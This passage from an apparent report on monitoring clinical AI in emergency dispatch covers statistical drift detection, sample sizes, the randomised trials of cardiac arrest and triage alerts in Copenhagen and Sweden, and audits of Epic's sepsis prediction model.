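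The paper points to procedures for handling the false alarms that come with frequent checks. These limit the expected share of alarms that are false, and they keep working as new tests arrive. The paper is more tentative about the shortage of ground truth, which it lists as an open problem at nearly every stage. One suggestion is to use the available reviews for the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. Another is to use a stand-in for the true outcome, such as a billing code or a laboratory result, though according to the paper, stand-ins add noise and can degrade over time.

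Formal tests would be clearly better than waiting for someone to complain, and they require a centre to state in advance what drop it would accept. But they favour the system, because the null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong. A centre a tenth the size of Copenhagen's would have about 21 confirmed cardiac arrests in a quarter. If its detector's sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, a test at the 5% significance level would miss the drop about six times in ten. A result of "no significant decline" would then be weak evidence that the detector still worked, but managers could easily take it as proof.

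Reviewing the most uncertain cases can miss errors in emergency calls. If a detector cannot process a caller's Nepali, it may give the call a score close to zero. That score counts as quite certain, so nobody reviews the call. The paper also doesn't cover generative AI, so it is of little use to a centre that wants to monitor a voice agent or a translation tool.

### Looking for missed emergencies

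A crew discovers a false alert when it arrives to find the patient awake, but when the system misses an emergency, there is no alert to check. A centre that reviews only its alerts can therefore calculate positive predictive value but not sensitivity. To calculate sensitivity, it also has to review calls the system didn't flag.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend that auditors review a random sample of unflagged cases without knowing the system's output. They cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. An auditor who can see that the detector did not flag a case may be just as easily swayed.

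When the emergency is rare, reviewers must check many randomly chosen calls to find the ones a detector missed. The Copenhagen detector left about 163,000 calls unflagged, and roughly 167 of them, or one in 980, were cardiac arrests. An auditor who listened to 500 of the unflagged calls at random would probably find no missed arrests. That result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 0.6% of unflagged calls. But 0.6% of 163,000 is nearly 1,000 missed arrests, so the result would also be consistent with a detector that missed half of all cardiac arrests.

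A centre is more likely to find misses if it also reviews calls with a higher risk of containing one, such as those that scored just below the threshold, those where a second call came from the same address, and those where the crew began resuscitation. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing these targeted samples separately from the random one. If the centre combines them without weighting, the estimated miss rate will be far too high.

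Software can now check every call, but the evidence that Abou Mrad and colleagues review is discouraging for centres that might use a language model as the auditor. In a test of eight designs, AI judges did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. In a paediatric evaluation, judges that had to choose pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe. Small changes to a judge's instructions can also alter its results considerably. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, a new instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

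Tools that write or translate text still need a reviewer, because no registry records whether a translation was right. When the reviewer is an AI judge, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians check a sample of its verdicts and plot the disagreements on a CUSUM chart. A rise could mean that the tool, the judge or the mix of cases has changed. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled helps to show which. Nobody seems to have tried this in a dispatch centre.

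### Linking calls to outcomes

For cardiac arrest, it is better to start from the patients known to have had one. Blomberg and colleagues used patients' personal identification numbers to match each call to the Danish cardiac arrest registry, so they could find the missed arrests without anyone listening to 163,000 recordings. The ambulance service in *Increasing bystander CPR* built its own registry from call recordings, crews' reports, defibrillator downloads and hospital records.

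*Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* recommends that Swedish dispatch centres audit every call about a registered cardiac arrest and extract the registry data once a month. A sample can be enough where there are too many calls to audit them all. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* assessed dispatchers using a random sample of 1,000 cardiac arrest calls, and a sample of that size would estimate a detector's sensitivity to within about two percentage points.

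However, registries have gaps, which matter most for the tools that can do the most harm. The registry in *Increasing bystander CPR* covers cardiac arrests that ambulance crews treated. If a tool sends a caller to a nurse line and no ambulance goes, the patient will not appear in such a registry, even if he dies. To find these patients, the centre would need permission to match its unflagged calls against hospital admissions and death records. Finding missed strokes, sepsis and internal bleeding requires the same kind of search.

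Ground truth also arrives late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested a monitor that raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm came soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a week late, it came several simulation steps later. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, the simulation ended before the alarm was raised. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A dispatch centre could similarly use the crew's finding at the scene, then correct it when the registry data arrive.

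The centre has to keep its own records until the registry data arrive. Luis and colleagues lost the raw monitoring data from one of their two trusts because the platform deleted them after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A centre that deletes its detector's scores after 30 days would have none left to match with registry data that take a month to arrive.

If a tool warns that a patient will deteriorate and a fast crew prevents it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective AI will therefore appear to degrade faster. This problem mostly doesn't affect cardiac arrest detectors, because the arrest has usually happened by the time of the call. For other tools, the cleanest remedy is to withhold predictions for a random share of patients, as the Copenhagen trial did with half of its alerts, but few centres would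 want to do that indefinitely. Statistical corrections are another option, but they depend on assumptions that have to hold the whole time.

### How long detection takes

Even with perfect linkage, a centre has to wait for enough emergencies to happen. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the handbook of the American standards institute, gives the number of cases needed for a one-sided test of whether a proportion has changed from p₀ to p₁:

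$$N \ge \frac{(z_\alpha s_0 + z_\beta s_1)^2}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here α is again the chance of a false alarm, β is the chance of missing a real change, each z is the matching point on the normal curve, and s₀ and s₁ measure how much single cases vary. With a 5% test and an 80% chance of detection, the two values of z are 1.645 and 0.842. For a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%,

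$$N \ge \left( \frac{1.645 \times 0.357 + 0.842 \times 0.433}{0.10} \right)^2 \approx 91$$

A fall to 80% is half as large but needs 342 arrests, nearly four times as many. Copenhagen's 1,110 confirmed arrests in 16 months come to about 69 a month, which gives these waiting times:

| | Arrests a month | Fall from 85% to 75% | Fall from 85% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, all callers | 69 | 1.3 months | 5 months |
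| A group with 5% of Copenhagen's cases | 3.5 | 26 months | 8 years |
| A centre a tenth the size | 7 | 13 months | 4 years |
| A group with 5% of that centre's cases | 0.35 | 22 years | 82 years |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every arrest is linked, that the centre knows the old sensitivity exactly, and that it runs one test at the end of the period. NIST's correction for small samples adds 10 arrests to the 91 and 20 to the 342. Downtime also lengthens the wait, because the detector produces no results to check while it is off. If the detector had processed every call in Copenhagen, the centre would have had about 93 usable arrests a month and could have detected the larger fall in one month.

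A large city can therefore watch for a serious decline in its overall figures, but not for one that affects only a minority of callers. If an update made the detector much worse for speakers of one language, the city might need two years of data to confirm it, and a small centre would have replaced the software long before it had enough. A good overall average is almost no evidence that the detector works well for these callers.

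A small centre could detect the larger fall sooner by accepting more false alarms. If it allowed a 20% chance of one, it would need 45 arrests, which would take six and a half months to accumulate instead of 13. That may be worthwhile if an alarm leads only to a closer look. Test calls in minority languages would also help with the shortage of cases, because the centre can make them without waiting for real emergencies.

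Pooling data helps more, since ten centres of Copenhagen's size using the same detector could find the larger fall in the 5% group in 2.6 months. Sharing recordings of emergency calls raises privacy problems, but Luis and colleagues show a way to avoid it. In their study, each hospital processed its own data and shared only summary results. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues still expect data silos to limit monitoring across organisations.

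Pooled figures can also hide a fault at one centre. Suppose ten small centres pool their results, and the detector's sensitivity at one of them falls from 85% to 75%, perhaps because of a new telephone system. The pooled figure falls only to 84%. Detecting that drop would take about 8,000 arrests, or nearly ten years, whereas the affected centre could detect the fault from its own data in 13 months. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, which applied CUSUM charts to hospitals, also stresses that a fair comparison has to allow for how many patients each hospital treats. Pooled charts suit faults that every centre shares, such as a bad software update, but each centre still needs its own chart.

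### Responding to an alarm

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends defining the tolerable rates of false alarms and missed problems before looking at the data, and recalibrating the thresholds at set intervals and after major changes such as a model update. Someone who sets a threshold after seeing the data can find a reason to discount a bad month. However, if a centre resets its baseline from recent data every quarter, the baseline will follow a slow decline and hide it, so at least one threshold should stay fixed.

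*Policy Cards* (2025) gives a worked example for an AI triage agent. A clinical board reviews the records every 14 days. Clinicians should review half of the cases within 15 minutes and judge 90% of the agent's escalations to have been warranted. If the agent issues a diagnosis or prescription by itself, or triages a patient without vital signs, the plan for withdrawing it takes effect. Rules this definite are easy to follow, even on a night shift. But the 90% target suits emergency calls poorly. Fewer than one in five of the Copenhagen detector's alerts were correct, and the simplest way to reach 90% would be to raise its alert threshold and miss more cardiac arrests. Neither performance target counts patients whom the agent should have escalated but did not.

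How fast a centre must act depends on what the tool does. If a voice agent has told a stroke patient to ring back on Monday, the centre should take it off calls at once, without waiting for a statistically significant result. A CUSUM alarm on a cardiac arrest detector is a reason to investigate, starting with ordinary explanations such as a new telephone system or a changed definition in the registry. The detector may well stay on in the meantime. Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests, and a detector with 75% sensitivity could still catch some of those they missed. Abou Mrad and colleagues likewise point out that switching off AI that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard.

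Someone also needs the authority to decide whether a system stays in use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes questions for an organisation's leaders about who monitors the system and what would make them shut it down. Suppliers can compare results from many sites, but Feng and colleagues see a conflict of interest in letting them monitor their own products, and expect hospitals and suppliers to share the work. In a dispatch centre, it makes sense for the shift supervisor to be able to switch a tool off immediately, and for a clinical lead who does not answer to the supplier to decide when to switch it back on.

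When an AI tool fails or is switched off, staff have to work without it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) says monitoring alone is insufficient and calls for documented fallback methods. According to *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), Canada's directive on automated decisions requires contingency plans or backup systems in case a system is unavailable. Drift is harder to handle because the system is still running and somebody has to decide to stop it. In Monterey County, the AI resolved 2,920 calls in a month, or about 97 a day, and switching it off would send all of those back to the call-takers. If the centre has cut staff since the launch, it may not have enough people to take them. Abou Mrad and colleagues want the fallback verified before release. A centre could repeat the check afterwards by switching the tool off for an hour on an ordinary weekday,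 and again on a busy Saturday night with extra staff standing by.

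## Controlled trials in emergency call handling

A call centre cannot tell whether its cardiac arrest detector helps anyone by counting the arrests it flags, because dispatchers would have recognised many of them unaided. It needs to compare calls where dispatchers saw the alerts with similar calls where the software ran but nobody saw its output. Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials among the 18 studies in their review, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden. The other studies analysed recordings, past records or simulated calls.

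### The Copenhagen recordings

*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested the Copenhagen detector on calls from 2014. The company Corti built the software, which turns audio into text and then classifies the text. The researchers labelled each call using the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and tested the model only on recordings it had not been trained on. They excluded arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew and those where someone had begun cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before calling, since the dispatcher had nothing to recognise. That left 108,607 calls, of which 918 were arrests.

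The model's sensitivity was 84.1%, against 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against 54, though its specificity was slightly lower (97.3% against 98.8%).

The difference of nearly 12 percentage points does not show how many more arrests dispatchers would recognise with the model's help. Of the 772 arrests the model detected, dispatchers had also recognised 655. The model detected 117 that dispatchers missed, and dispatchers recognised 10 that the model missed. If dispatchers had acted on every correct alert, they would have recognised 782 of the 918 arrests, or 85%. The recordings cannot show how many of the 117 they would have acted on. In those calls, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient and the dispatcher had more often failed to ask about consciousness, so a prompt might well have helped. However, the model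 classified each call only after processing the whole recording, when a live alert would have come too late.

### The trial on live calls

From September 2018 to December 2019 the same model ran on live calls. Blomberg and colleagues randomised its alerts in the following way:

1. The software listened to each call until the probability of an arrest passed the threshold.
2. A random number generator then assigned the call to the alert group or the control group, with equal chances.
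3. In the alert group, a warning appeared on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher could ignore it or accept it, and accepting it meant sending an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.
4. In the control group, the software stored the time of the alert and displayed nothing.
5. The researchers later matched the calls to the cardiac arrest registry. Evaluators who did not know which group a call belonged to listened to the confirmed arrests and noted when the dispatcher recognised them.

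Every dispatcher took calls in both groups, and could not distinguish a suppressed alert from a call that the model considered harmless.

The software randomised 5,242 of 5,847 alerts. The researchers then removed 4,588, including 4,283 for which the registry showed no arrest. They also removed repeat calls, calls from the police, and arrests where CPR was already under way. This left 654 arrests, 318 in the alert group and 336 in the control group. Removing false alerts after randomisation probably did little to bias the comparison, since what appeared on the screen could hardly affect whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. But it means the trial measured only the possible benefit of alerts, and not how 2,122 false warnings affected dispatchers' attention on other calls.

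Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests in the alert group and 90.5% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). They started CPR instructions in 64.8% and 61.9% of cases, respectively. The model was again more sensitive than the dispatchers across all the calls it processed (85.0% against 77.5%). It did not process 25% of the calls because its servers were too small for the load and went down.

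### Why an accurate model made no measurable difference

Only arrests that the model flagged could enter the trial, and these were mostly the easier ones, so dispatchers in the control group recognised 90.5% of arrests, compared with 77.5% overall. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between model and dispatchers in the recordings. That gain was impossible from 90.5%, because it would have meant recognising 100.5% of arrests. The problem could have been foreseen from the 2014 recordings, in which dispatchers had recognised 85% of the arrests that the model flagged.

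The trial also fell short of the 712 arrests it was meant to include, but reaching that number would have changed little. It would have needed about 1,740 arrests in each group, or about seven years of calls, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one observed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better with alerts, so the trial does not rule out a gain of four or five points, which would be well worth having.

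The evidence on speed is more discouraging. Dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert when they could see it, and 22 seconds after when it was hidden from them. Judging from the reported variation, the trial included enough arrests to rule out an average gain of more than about 15 seconds. Dispatchers seem to have kept listening to the caller much as before.

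In the alert group, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests despite the warning on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues attribute this to poor compliance and say they should have given dispatchers more training. The tool also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes, so dispatchers had no way to tell a correct alert from a false one.

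But ignoring the alerts was often reasonable. The model's positive predictive value of 17.8% includes alerts about arrests that the dispatcher had recognised or was about to. A dispatcher needs to know how often an alert is right when it contradicts her own judgement. With 1,519 extra full responses for 54 extra arrests, such alerts were right only about once in 29 times. A dispatcher who overrode them would nearly always be correct but would occasionally miss an arrest.

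The trial's protocol made this harder by having dispatchers either ignore the alert or send a full response. The 2019 paper had suggested using the alert to prompt the dispatcher to check breathing and consciousness again. At one in 29, that seems a better fit, because checking again takes a few seconds, while an unnecessary full response occupies a physician.

Training can also improve recognition of cardiac arrest without AI. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, describe a Danish programme that taught dispatchers to follow their existing protocol on every call. Recognition rose from 82% to 93%. The study compared recognition over time without randomisation, so something else may have contributed, but a centre considering an AI detector could reasonably try the training first.

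Later papers have sometimes treated the Copenhagen trial as a success. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, write that it "further validated real-time ML support" and quote its results of 93.1% and 90.5% without saying that the difference was not significant. Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching*, estimated what similar software could do for stroke patients, assuming that it can increase recognition of cardiac arrest by 16%. That figure matches the relative increase from 72.5% to 84.1% in the recordings. The trial, published over a year earlier, had found no such effect on live calls.

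### A Swedish trial in which staff followed the tool

Swedish dispatchers were much more willing to take a model's advice, perhaps because it addressed a question they already had. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for it. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. The server calculated a risk score for each patient, then at random either showed the dispatcher which patient had the highest score or, in the control group, stored the scores without displaying them.

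The trial ran at two centres from February 2021 to December 2024 and included 1,245 decisions about which patient should get the first ambulance. The researchers judged how sick each patient was by the National Early Warning Score, which they calculated from vital signs recorded by crews or hospitals. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, or to one of those tied for sickest, in 68.3% of cases with the tool and 62.5% without it (P = .047). Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, only about seven points less than dispatchers achieved without the tool.

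The recommendation had a much clearer effect on dispatchers' behaviour. They chose the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the recommendation, compared with 54.0% in the control group, when they could not. Spangler and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had always followed the recommendation, the first ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient in 72.2% of cases.

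The trial also revealed a fault in the display. A coloured marker showed whether the model's confidence was high or low. The model was more accurate when its confidence was high (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed the model's advice about equally often in both cases. Tests of the model alone would have shown that the marker was informative, but not that dispatchers made little use of it.

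The benefit to patients is less certain. The researchers stopped at 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500 so that the work could go into a doctoral thesis. They also report that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is significant. Some dispatchers may have pressed the button again when they did not get a recommendation. Of the 350 randomisations that the researchers excluded for breaking the protocol, 200 had begun in the control group. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

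Even so, a flawed randomised trial is better evidence of a tool's effect than a comparison of outcomes before and after its introduction. *Implementation of an ai-enabled multimodal emergency care system*, from Anyang in China, reports that after launch, median response time fell from 9.8 to 6.7 minutes and the share of cardiac arrests in which crews restored a heartbeat rose from 18% to 31%. These improvements are large, but without a group of callers who went through the old system over the same months, it is hard to separate the AI's effect from that of everything else that changed.

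### Newer tests on recordings and simulated calls

Other cardiac arrest models have performed less well than Copenhagen's, even on recordings. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe a Swedish model that recognised 36% of 851 arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. By the end of the call, the two performed equally well. The model recognised 52 arrests that dispatchers missed and missed 38 that they recognised. Its main potential benefit is therefore faster recognition, but the Copenhagen alerts had no visible effect on speed.

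Stroke is harder to recognise by telephone. In *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) ran a model on Copenhagen call recordings. According to *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, the model's sensitivity was 63.0%, against 52.7% for call-takers, and its positive predictive value was 24.9%, against 17.1%. Unlike the cardiac arrest detector, it did better on both measures, which is encouraging because a centre could catch more strokes without sending more crews to people who are not having one.

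*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, combined a retrospective analysis with an exploratory evaluation of an AI model. Neither of the two randomised trials in Lee and colleagues' review tested a stroke model.

ChatCPR, an open-source AI agent, goes further than an alert by coaching the bystander through CPR. In a 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, researchers compared how well popular AI models gave CPR instructions and then tested ChatCPR. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that ChatCPR scored 100% on guideline-based checklists in simulations and 99–100% in comparisons with recordings of real calls, significantly better than the human dispatchers.

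A checklist can measure whether the agent gave the right instructions, but not whether a frightened caller would have moved a heavy man off a bed and started chest compressions. The dispatchers on the recordings had to respond to whatever the caller did next, which a comparison with a finished call cannot reproduce. The researchers present ChatCPR as support for dispatchers and say it still needs real-world trials. The obvious outcome to measure in such a trial is the time until the first chest compression.

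Lee and colleagues' review includes other results that look good overall but less so when the remaining errors are considered. One triage model was more accurate than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) and over-triaged less, but it under-triaged more (8.1% against 6.7%). In a test on written scenarios, the language model GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about which ambulance request should come first in 76.5% of cases. Agreement rose to 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous, but those are the cases where a dispatcher would need the least help.

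### Measuring the model, the alert and the response

The trials suggest a way to break down a detector's benefit after launch. Let a be the share of calls that the software processes, s its sensitivity, m the share of flagged arrests that dispatchers would miss without an alert, and r the share of those that the alert leads them to recognise. Then

$$\text{extra arrests recognised, per arrest} = a \times s \times m \times r$$

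In Copenhagen, a was 0.75, s was 0.85 and m was 0.095. The fall in missed arrests from 9.5% to 6.9% gives a best estimate for r of 0.27, though the true value could be zero. Multiplying the four gives 1.7 extra arrests recognised per 100. If the servers had never failed, the figure would have been 2.2. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, it would have been 6, even with the downtime. These figures are rough because the trial excluded some kinds of calls, but they suggest that improving the dispatchers' response would have achieved much more than preventing server failures.

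A centre that records only the model's output can calculate a and s. To calculate the other two, it also has to log when each alert appeared, when the dispatcher recognised the arrest and what the dispatcher sent. It also needs some calls with suppressed alerts, because a dispatcher who recognises an arrest just after an alert might have recognised it without the alert. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, an independent assessment from 2021, describes the Copenhagen system as in use in the city. When a trial has found no clear benefit from a tool, a service that uses it has a particular reason to keep measuring whether it helps.

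After a trial, the software could continue to hide a small share of alerts at random, perhaps one in ten, and record what the dispatcher does. In one city, this would be far too slow to measure changes in how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognise, but it would show changes in how they respond to alerts much sooner. About 45 decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Sweden, between 54.0% and 80.9%. Copenhagen's software randomised about 330 alerts a month, true and false, so hiding a tenth would give about 33 comparison calls a month, with no need to wait for registry data. If dispatchers began to act the same way whether or not they saw an alert, the centre would know that they had stopped using the tool.

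The calls with hidden alerts also show how well dispatchers perform without the detector. If dispatchers come to rely on it and listen less carefully, they will miss more arrests when the alert is hidden. The gap between the two groups will then widen, and the software will appear to be helping more. The centre should therefore also compare the hidden-alert calls with dispatchers' performance before launch. Spangler and colleagues checked for the opposite effect, in which dispatchers learn from the tool and improve even without it, and found no trend in the control group over nearly four years.

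### When withholding alerts is ethical

In 32 of the control group's cardiac arrests, the software flagged the call, but the trial kept the warning off the screen and the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest. Patients' relatives might reasonably object to withholding the warnings.

The best defence of withholding alerts from the control group is that nobody knew whether they would help. Control patients received the same care as everyone in Copenhagen had before, and false alerts could have diverted ambulances from other people. In the trial, dispatchers also failed to recognise 22 arrests when they could see the alert. This defence weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. It fails if dispatchers have come to depend on the alerts, or if the centre has dropped other checks because of them, since hiding an alert would then leave a caller worse off than before the software existed.

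Consent is difficult to obtain because a person reporting a cardiac arrest cannot stop to discuss a study. In Copenhagen, researchers obtained written consent from dispatchers but not from patients, and the regional ethics committee waived the need for approval. In Sweden, the review board also allowed the trial to proceed without prior consent, but the researchers wrote to patients afterwards to tell them about the experiment and let them withdraw, although this could not undo any delay. The researchers lost 250 of 1,495 decisions (17%) as a result.

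The Swedish researchers also limited the possible harm. They included only patients whom a nurse had judged to be low priority and who were due to get an ambulance in any case. A monitoring committee was in place to review any safety incidents, but none were reported. Because the trial excluded the most urgent patients, it cannot show how the tool would work for them.

A centre that plans to keep hiding some alerts from dispatchers can estimate the harm in advance. About 41 cardiac arrests a month qualified for the Copenhagen analysis, so hiding a tenth of the alerts would affect about 49 arrests a year. On the trial's best estimate, dispatchers would miss roughly one more arrest each year as a result, or three at the upper end of the confidence interval. That is hard to justify as a permanent routine in one city, because data on recognition accumulate so slowly. Hiding alerts for a few weeks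 after a major update, or sharing a study between many centres, would yield more information for the same risk.

A centre could also run a milder trial after an update by randomising between the old version's alerts and the new version's, so that every caller has some protection. Another option is to delay the alert by 30 seconds instead of hiding it. This would test whether early alerts speed up recognition, and would still warn a dispatcher who had missed the arrest. Trials of voice agents raise the opposite ethical concern, because the comparison group speaks to a human call-taker. Sending a random tenth of callers to a person is easy to defend, provided the centre has enough people to answer them.

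## Field studies and audits of alert systems in use

An agency can learn how often alerts are right without hiding them from its staff. If it keeps good records, outsiders can match each alert with what happened afterwards. Researchers and city auditors have done this for two kinds of alert system: software that predicts sepsis in hospital patients, and microphones that detect gunfire so that police can respond. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals had installed the sepsis software and more than 100 American cities had installed the microphones. Neither system processes emergency calls, but much of what went wrong with them could also happen in a dispatch centre.

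### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

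Researchers at the University of Michigan got a much lower ranking score, 0.63, when they tested the model on their own hospital's patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommends, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

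Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital needs to do before launch. But the ranking score of 0.63 covers every possible threshold, and although a higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, the model would have missed even more than 67% of the patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the first version had fixed coefficients, so there was probably little else to tune. Epic also cited a preprint in which the model beat the existing warning score at a Colorado health system, MedCity News (2021) reported. Both results can be true, since the model may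 predict poorly and still do better than that score.

The company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is 7% of the patients with sepsis, and the Michigan researchers cited the same 7% as evidence that the model added little. The model flagged roughly 6,900 stays, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients for each of the 183. The comparable figure for Copenhagen's cardiac arrest detector was 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest detected.

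Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the two teams' results differed because they had defined sepsis differently, not because Epic had miscalculated. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. It had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to recognise cases that clinicians had already identified.

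In a later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers took the scores the model had already produced for 77,000 patients and discarded the later ones in stages. With every score included, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, so most of the model's apparent skill came from data that existed because a doctor was already worried.

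A test of a call-taking tool can be misleading if the recordings include the dispatcher's response to the emergency. When a dispatcher recognises a cardiac arrest, the recording usually includes instructions to push on the patient's chest, and a detector that processes the whole recording can use those words. In the 2019 Copenhagen test, the model flagged 98% of the arrests that dispatchers had recognised, but only 46% of those they had missed. The instructions can't explain the whole difference, because some arrests are easier for both dispatchers and models to recognise, and the model was usually faster than the dispatchers. Testers could measure the effect of the instructions by cutting each recording at the moment the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

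### The first weeks of COVID-19

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the same model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, lining up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before that date and three weeks after it, the hospitals' combined daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while their number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the volume and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

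Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the change. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts a day would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The actual share was 21%, so the patients must also have changed, presumably because many now had COVID-19. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. They note that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections.

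On a control chart of the weekly figures, with the eight weeks before the first case as the baseline, the share of patients with an alert moves outside three standard deviations in the second week of the outbreak. The number of alerts stays within three standard deviations until the third or fourth week, because falling patient numbers masked the change. A single hospital's figures would be noisier than these pooled ones, but a dispatch centre could easily chart alerts per 1,000 calls next to the weekly total.

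### What the second version achieved

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients' data. Epic trained it on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics close together and the patient's organ function worsens around the same time. In a 2025 study of 35,076 emergency department visits, the new version had a ranking score of 0.90, against 0.77 for the old one.

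Three more studies followed in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version in live use at four health systems while the old one ran silently on the same patients. Dutta and colleagues silently ran a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version, without local training, using scores generated silently at three Boston-area hospitals.

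| Study | Version | Stays or visits | Ranking score | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | First | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Second | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

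The two middle rows are the most useful comparison because both versions scored the same patients and the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new version was better at all four health systems. But the threshold needed to catch 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss far too many cases.

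The 60% also excludes patients whom the model could not score in time. In the first hour, the model cannot give a reliable score without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without having had one. With these patients included, the threshold would have caught about 42% of sepsis cases in advance. Server failures in Copenhagen similarly lowered the share of cardiac arrests that its detector could catch.

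Dutta and colleagues showed that the measured accuracy of sepsis alerts depends on how sepsis is defined. They checked one set of scores against three definitions that American hospitals use, under which 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 patients had sepsis. The share of correct alerts was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, but only 5.9% and 6.8% under the other two. If a hospital changed definitions between two audits, this share could fall by about half even if the model had not changed.

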